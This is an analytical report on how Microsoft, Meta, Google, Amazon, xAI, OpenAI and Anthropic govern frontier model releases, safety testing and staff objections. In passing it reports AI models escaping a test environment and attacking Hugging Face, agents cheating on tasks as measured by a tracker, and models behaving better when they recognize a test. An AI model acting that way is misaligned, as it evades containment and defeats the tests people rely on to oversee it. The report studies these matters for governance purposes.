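Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, starts with a screening test for early signs of danger. The test measures scientific reasoning, planning, software engineering and other general abilities that tend to develop before dangerous ones. It does not yet check whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Microsoft screens a model during the first phase of training, after each main phase and before release, then at least every six months.

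A model with frontier abilities gets a deeper assessment. Testers try to draw out everything it can do, for example by connecting it to tools, and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The risk is medium if the model helps someone with a doctorate make a known biological weapon, and high if it gives meaningful help to someone with only a general scientific education. Microsoft can release low- and medium-risk models with ordinary safeguards. It has to add protections to high- and critical-risk models and retest them until the rating falls to medium or below. If it cannot reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

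The results then go to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft’s AI governance program (or their delegates)", who make the final decision. The framework doesn't name these officers, but the wording suggests they are outside Mustafa Suleyman's model-building unit. If so, someone outside the unit can refuse a release. However, the framework doesn't limit who can be a delegate, so an officer could pass the decision to someone closer to the launch.

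The officers receive the test results with a recommendation for release. They must also judge whether the staff honestly tried to find the model's full abilities. Nobody has to write the case against release, although Dewatripont and Tirole's economic model suggests that a separate advocate for caution would find more of the evidence.

The promise to pause is also incomplete. In February 2026, Microsoft added two dangers to its list: models that escape human control and models that manipulate people on a large scale. It has not yet set risk levels for either, so it is unclear what result would trigger a pause.

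### Who gives the final approval

Meta identifies its decision-maker more clearly, but that person also runs the unit that builds the models. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments and reports to the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. One passage lets either of them approve a model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards, but another requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment. The director might be able to delay a model, but would have to oppose their own boss to do so if he wanted to launch it.

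Wang must also give the director enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk assessment. A written promise like this would have helped the testers at the fictional company Larkfield, who got a fifth of the chips they needed. But Wang, who has to keep the promise at Meta, needs the same computing power to train models.

Two groups outside Wang's unit might act as a check on it. Meta requires a risk review for every launch, and a separate governance team periodically examines how well product teams follow the rules. Meta calls this a "Lines of Defense" model, which Schuett could not find at any big technology company in 2022. The framework does not specify what happens if the launch review objects to a model that Wang has approved.

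Google is vaguer about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before Google releases a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. The one-paragraph governance chapter identifies nobody. A member of the research group GovAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objected that the chapter leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also called for clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

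According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while products built on the models go through other reviews, some of them central. The report does not list the forum's members. It also describes a council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors that advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence but does not approve individual models.

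Google published both documents before August 2026, when it gave Koray Kavukcuoglu the final say on major decisions for the lab. If those decisions include model releases, he can approve the release of Gemini, which he is also responsible for delivering.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* requires testers to report any model that crosses a danger threshold to the senior vice president over the model team and to two people outside that team, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. A rule like this could have kept Cruise's lawyers from meeting regulators uninformed. After receiving the report, Amazon's "senior leadership" decides whether to release the model. The framework does not specify whether the chief security officer alone can stop a release or only argue against it.

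Amazon's thresholds are high. A model meets the weapons threshold only if it could guide a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model falls just short, Amazon still considers the test results in its ordinary launch process, but the testers don't have to send a special report to the three executives.

xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but does not identify who makes that judgment. The company assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers, without explaining where they work or whether they can delay a launch.

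Whoever makes the final decision, a reviewer who wants to block a model may be told that similar models are already available. When Google judges whether a risk is acceptable, it can take into account that a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what is already available. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, since blocking it may protect nobody, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

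### Who tests the models

At its strictest level, the car industry's standard requires a safety reviewer to be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. None of the five frameworks is detailed enough to show that a company meets all three conditions, and Meta's arrangement appears to fail them. Its director of risk reports to the head of the model-building unit, who also provides the director's resources and must approve deployments.

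At Microsoft, staff independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside experts, so developers cannot block outside review of a model they are worried about. These experts sometimes only review Microsoft's own tests instead of testing the model themselves. Microsoft's framework also does not specify who pays them or who runs the first screening. If developers ran the screening, they could influence whether a model reached the more independent stage.

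In its 2025 report to the G7's Hiroshima AI process, Microsoft described its AI Red Team as independent of product groups and responsible for attacking models considered high-risk. Developers generally run these attacks on other models themselves. Whether a model is tested independently therefore depends on an earlier decision about how dangerous it is.

At Google, the testers who moved to global affairs in September 2026 now have separate managers, which helps with the first condition. They still use the lab's computing power, and the lab's own forum approved releases when Google last described the process. Amazon's framework does not specify where its testers sit in the company. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier* came from a group called Amazon Nova Responsible AI. The group's name includes the name of the models it tested, so it may have been close to their developers,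 but Amazon also used outside testers.

Even a reviewer who met the car industry's standard could only make a recommendation, so companies also need a rule for what happens when the reviewer recommends against a release.

### When staff object

Staff who cannot stop a release may still be able to report that the company is breaking its own rules. Microsoft offers an anonymous channel and promises to protect employees from retaliation. Meta promises the same, but says the reporting procedure for its framework is still in development.

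Meta will send every report to its internal governance team, the director of risk and the chief AI officer. An employee who believes the chief AI officer approved a model too early would therefore be complaining partly to the person responsible. Anonymity offers less protection when only a few people know about a particular test result.

xAI (2025) let employees report violations anonymously, protected them from retaliation and recognized their right to warn government agencies. The version of June 2026 dropped these assurances. It still lists "employee escalation" as one way for the company to learn about dangerous incidents.

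The same revision removed two numerical limits. One required a model to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The other, a weak one, allowed a model to lie in up to half of the cases in a test of honesty. Even a weak limit gives staff a definite standard to cite. An employee could show that a model had answered 8% of the restricted questions when the limit was 5%, but it is much harder to show that unnamed managers were wrong to call a risk acceptable.

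The table compares what the companies have published. A company whose policy entry is blank may still have protections elsewhere.

| Company | Who approves a release | Independence of testers | Role of the board | Protection for staff who object | Published evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The lab's Launch Review forum; members not named | Some testers have managers outside the lab | Some directors sit on an advisory council | Not in the governance chapter | Report on the release of Gemini 3 |
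| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates; not named | Red team is separate from product groups, but tests only high-risk models | General oversight | Anonymous channel and a ban on retaliation | No release decision confirmed |
| Meta | Chief AI officer; one passage also allows the director of risk | Director of risk reports to the head of the model-building unit | General oversight of compliance | Promised; procedure in development | Reports promised; use not confirmed |
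| Amazon | "Senior leadership" | Not specified; outsiders helped test Nova Premier | Not in the governance chapter | Not in the governance chapter | Evaluation of Nova Premier |
| xAI | Not named | Not specified | Not mentioned | Dropped in June 2026 | Not confirmed |

None of the five frameworks sets out a fixed process for bringing a disagreement about a model to the directors. Meta's and Microsoft's boards oversee compliance, but neither company's framework requires anyone to tell the board about a dispute before the model is released. NASA's experience suggests that having a way to bring disputes to top leaders is not enough, but without one, directors may learn about a dispute only after an accident.

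### What the law requires

The EU has gone furthest in giving an outside body power over models. Its rules for general-purpose AI took effect on August 2, 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later and include the power to demand access to a model and to recall it. A recall comes after release, so it cannot replace a company's own decision to block a model, but the possibility of one gives managers a reason to listen to their own reviewers.

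Commitment 8 of the EU's voluntary code of practice covers responsibility and resources for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Measure 1.1, in the edition published by the Future of Life Institute, says a company's framework must describe how the company has allocated this responsibility. The company must settle the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Google provides a single paragraph and xAI doesn't name its risk owners, so a regulator would have little to check.

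The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter also saw a weakness in whistleblower protection. They recommended that the EU's AI Office set up its own channel for reports about AI that allows anonymous communication.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance. It also protects employees who work on severe AI risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and requires those developers to offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. xAI's staff in California may therefore have legal protection that their company's framework no longer mentions. The law counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

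According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, developers would send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's emergency office, which would keep them confidential.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

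The penalties are small compared with the value of a launch. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a better model earned Larkfield an extra $10 million a week. At that rate, Larkfield would lose as much from a delay of about 17 hours as from the maximum penalty. A violation could cost a company far more in lawsuits and lost customers, but the company would not delay a launch because of the fine alone.

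A law that holds companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones. If a framework names the executive who must approve each release, a regulator can check whether that person did, but it is much harder to check whether a company kept a promise of "appropriate oversight". New York's regulator could reduce this problem by using its rulemaking powers to ask for more detail.

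Both state laws may also face challenges from the federal government. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not itself repeal either state law.

### Promises and evidence of use

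Google and Amazon have published the best evidence that companies use their own safety frameworks. Google released a report explaining why it judged Gemini 3 safe to deploy. It gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other outside evaluators. Amazon published its tests of Nova Premier against its own danger thresholds. These reports are good evidence that testing took place, but they contain little about whether a reviewer could have stopped the release.

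Meta has promised to publish a report on each release that describes the test results and the internal process that led to the recommendation to deploy. If these reports include objections and managers' answers to them, outsiders could see whether the director of risk has any influence.

A list of approved models is weak evidence of whether a company's reviewers can block a release. Suppose a company has a working review that would reject one model in 20. It would still have a 60% chance of approving ten models in a row, so ten approvals would not distinguish it from a company whose managers approve everything. The chance would fall below 5% only at 59 straight approvals.

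A company that rejects few model releases may still have strong reviewers. Google's framework expects developers to improve the safeguards and retest them until the remaining risk is acceptable, so a reviewer's influence would show up in those changes. Without revealing how to misuse a model, companies could report how often a safety test led them to add a safeguard or postpone a launch, and how often an executive overruled the testers.

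## OpenAI and Anthropic as a comparison

If AI units are careless because each is only one of its company's many businesses, standalone AI companies should be more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic bear the full commercial cost of a scandal over their models, and they have no advertising or phone division asking for features.

However, they also bear the full cost of a delay. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would ruin its maker, and three more months of testing would cut this to 1%. If waiting also carries a 20% risk that customers and investors leave and the company fails, the company's chance of survival is 79% if it waits and 90% if it launches now. Managers who cared only about survival would launch. A conglomerate's AI unit with the same model would do better to wait if its parent paid its bills during the delay. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle which kind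 of company should be more careful.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

In 2023, OpenAI stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, Safety Systems dealt with current models, while Superalignment prepared for AI more capable than people. The third team, Preparedness, assessed the newest models for catastrophic risks. Its head said in a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, that the team studied how the harm malicious people could do with AI would change over time.

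OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had taken second place to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. The team never received the promised computing power, according to a *Fortune* report cited by Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. Evidently, safety teams at standalone companies can also lose out to other teams for computing power.

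Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained at the company. He was a critic of OpenAI and the figures are his estimate, but several well-known departures are consistent with his account.

Two later closures are weaker evidence of a change in how OpenAI checks its models. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". That team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, so closing it did not necessarily remove anyone from reviewing releases.

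In March 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centers, The Information reported. Safety moved under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Securing money and hardware took up the extra time that the head of a standalone AI company should, in principle, have for model safety compared with the head of a conglomerate.

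### The July 2026 merger

In July, a month before Google decided to move some of its testers out of its lab, OpenAI tied its safety teams more closely to research. The teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical newsletter article. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese.

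Chen said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In his memo to staff, he also attributed the change to OpenAI's much faster model training and shorter release cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

Suppose Larkfield needs four weeks for a final safety review. The review takes up 15% of the cycle if the company releases a model every 26 weeks, but two-thirds if it releases one every six weeks, and managers will then want to shorten it. Safety staff who are involved from the start can do some of the work earlier, but they will still be short of time if a serious fault turns up late.

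Critics argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Glaese and Chen do not run the product teams, so they may have less reason than a sales manager to rush a launch. But they answer for research, and training models more slowly would make their results look worse. Meta's director of risk is in a similar position. At OpenAI, warnings that used to go straight to Altman must now get past Glaese and Chen first.

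### Who is responsible for preparedness

OpenAI has repeatedly changed who leads its preparedness work. It moved Aleksander Mądry to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. The company then told Obsolete that several teams shared the work. It hired another head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, in early 2026, but he had left the post by August.

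That month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes the company's reply that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, "our head of safety". As Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the two sides agree that different people are responsible for different subjects but disagree about whether this still amounts to a team.

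Having someone consider the subjects together matters more than the name. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at planning could be dangerous if it combined the two, and a specialist in either subject might not raise the alarm. Jain could do this job while running the rest of safety. The risk was real, since OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment weeks earlier and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

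### OpenAI's release rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) routes release decisions separately, from the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left the company in July 2026.

OpenAI's board has a stronger power than the boards described in the five conglomerates' frameworks. In September 2024, the company gave a board committee authority to delay model launches over safety concerns, Peters reported in The Verge. Altman is not on the committee. But the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests, so the committee may be like Aghion and Tirole's poorly informed boss.

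OpenAI has also loosened its written limits. Its 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. Under the 2025 version, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). The *Financial Times* reported the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI said such descriptions were unfair and that its safety practices were rigorous.

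OpenAI was a standalone company before and after these changes, so that status cannot explain them. Competition better explains the clause about rivals, which mentions it directly. Preparations for a stock market listing may explain some of the 2026 reorganizations, since the company described its cuts that summer as "streamlining".

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and said the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's account supports Schein's view that staff follow what leaders reward, although a company could also change its launch schedule without changing its leaders.

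In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This arrangement could give the assessors an insider's access while leaving them free to criticize. As in Gujarat, that freedom depends largely on who can end the arrangement when the findings are unwelcome.

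### Who decides at Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff, many of them safety researchers, founded Anthropic in 2021. If a company's origins and purpose were enough to protect safety work, Anthropic would be the most likely place to see that effect.

Anthropic's safety staff are still not separate from the people who build and sell its models. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe to deploy. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the company's trust before deploying it. The officer, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He understood the models better than almost any outside reviewer could, but he would not have met the car industry's strictest standard of independence.

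In 2025, some of Anthropic's testers worked in its policy division, led by co-founder Jack Clark, *Fortune* reported. Their group, the Frontier Red Team, looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, such as hacking. Google's 2026 transfer therefore had a precedent at a standalone company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is above management and elects a majority of the board. The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they do not profit when a successful launch raises the share price. According to *Fortune*'s account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the seven co-founders also have control through a company they own, which holds one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

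These arrangements make it hard for shareholders to force a faster launch, but they do much less to help a safety researcher who wants a slower one. The trust can choose directors who care about safety, and those directors can replace the chief executive, but the trust does not approve individual models. The founders' votes protect management from both impatient and cautious investors. Much therefore depends on the founders' judgment, as it does at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

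The protection could also weaken. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it. The founders' control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

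The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous. Kaplan had defended the decision, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. His argument has some force, because a pause by one company may only send customers to a less careful one. But the commitments would have mattered most when competitors were racing ahead, and OpenAI had already used rivals' behavior as a reason for flexibility.

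Microsoft's framework, revised the same month, still included a promise to pause, so the conglomerate made the stronger written commitment on this point. Microsoft would also lose less by pausing, because Copilot does not depend on Microsoft's own models.

The statement does not claim that other AI companies are safer. Critics can find a company's risks unacceptable even if it is the most careful in its industry. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, whose safety index ranked Anthropic first in December 2025 but gave it only a C+.

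### Comparing the scores

In that edition of the index, OpenAI also got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, xAI and Meta each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. The two leaders were standalone companies, but so was xAI, which had not yet become part of SpaceX and got the same grade as Meta, a conglomerate. The index gives credit for publishing policies and test results, so a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as poor practice.

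In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The standalone companies have the two best scores, but the gap between Google's two models is about 14 times the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. Both Google models come from the same conglomerate, so corporate structure alone cannot explain the scores. They are from different generations, and Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so differences in size or training may matter more.

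Even leaving out Google's worse model, four companies are too few to show a pattern. If company type made no difference, the two standalone companies would take the top two places one time in six by chance. OpenAI and Anthropic are also not fully independent examples, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and staff have since moved between the two.

The company whose safety teams had the most turbulent year also had the lowest cheating rate. The mergers may have helped, as Chen hoped, or OpenAI's training methods may have improved regardless of who managed the safety staff. Cheating is only one kind of misbehavior, and an agent that never cheats could still give a user useful advice on making a weapon. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test.

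xAI offers a different comparison, because the same developer changed from a standalone company to part of a conglomerate in February 2026. Four months later, it dropped its written protections for employees who report violations, as someone who blames conglomerates would predict. But Elon Musk led it before and after the acquisition, and its safety grade was already poor.

Both kinds of company face commercial pressure, which complicates every comparison. Google's engineers described missed deadlines and constant crunch time despite their parent's advertising profits. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has to meet those commitments even if its trustees don't care about next quarter's sales.
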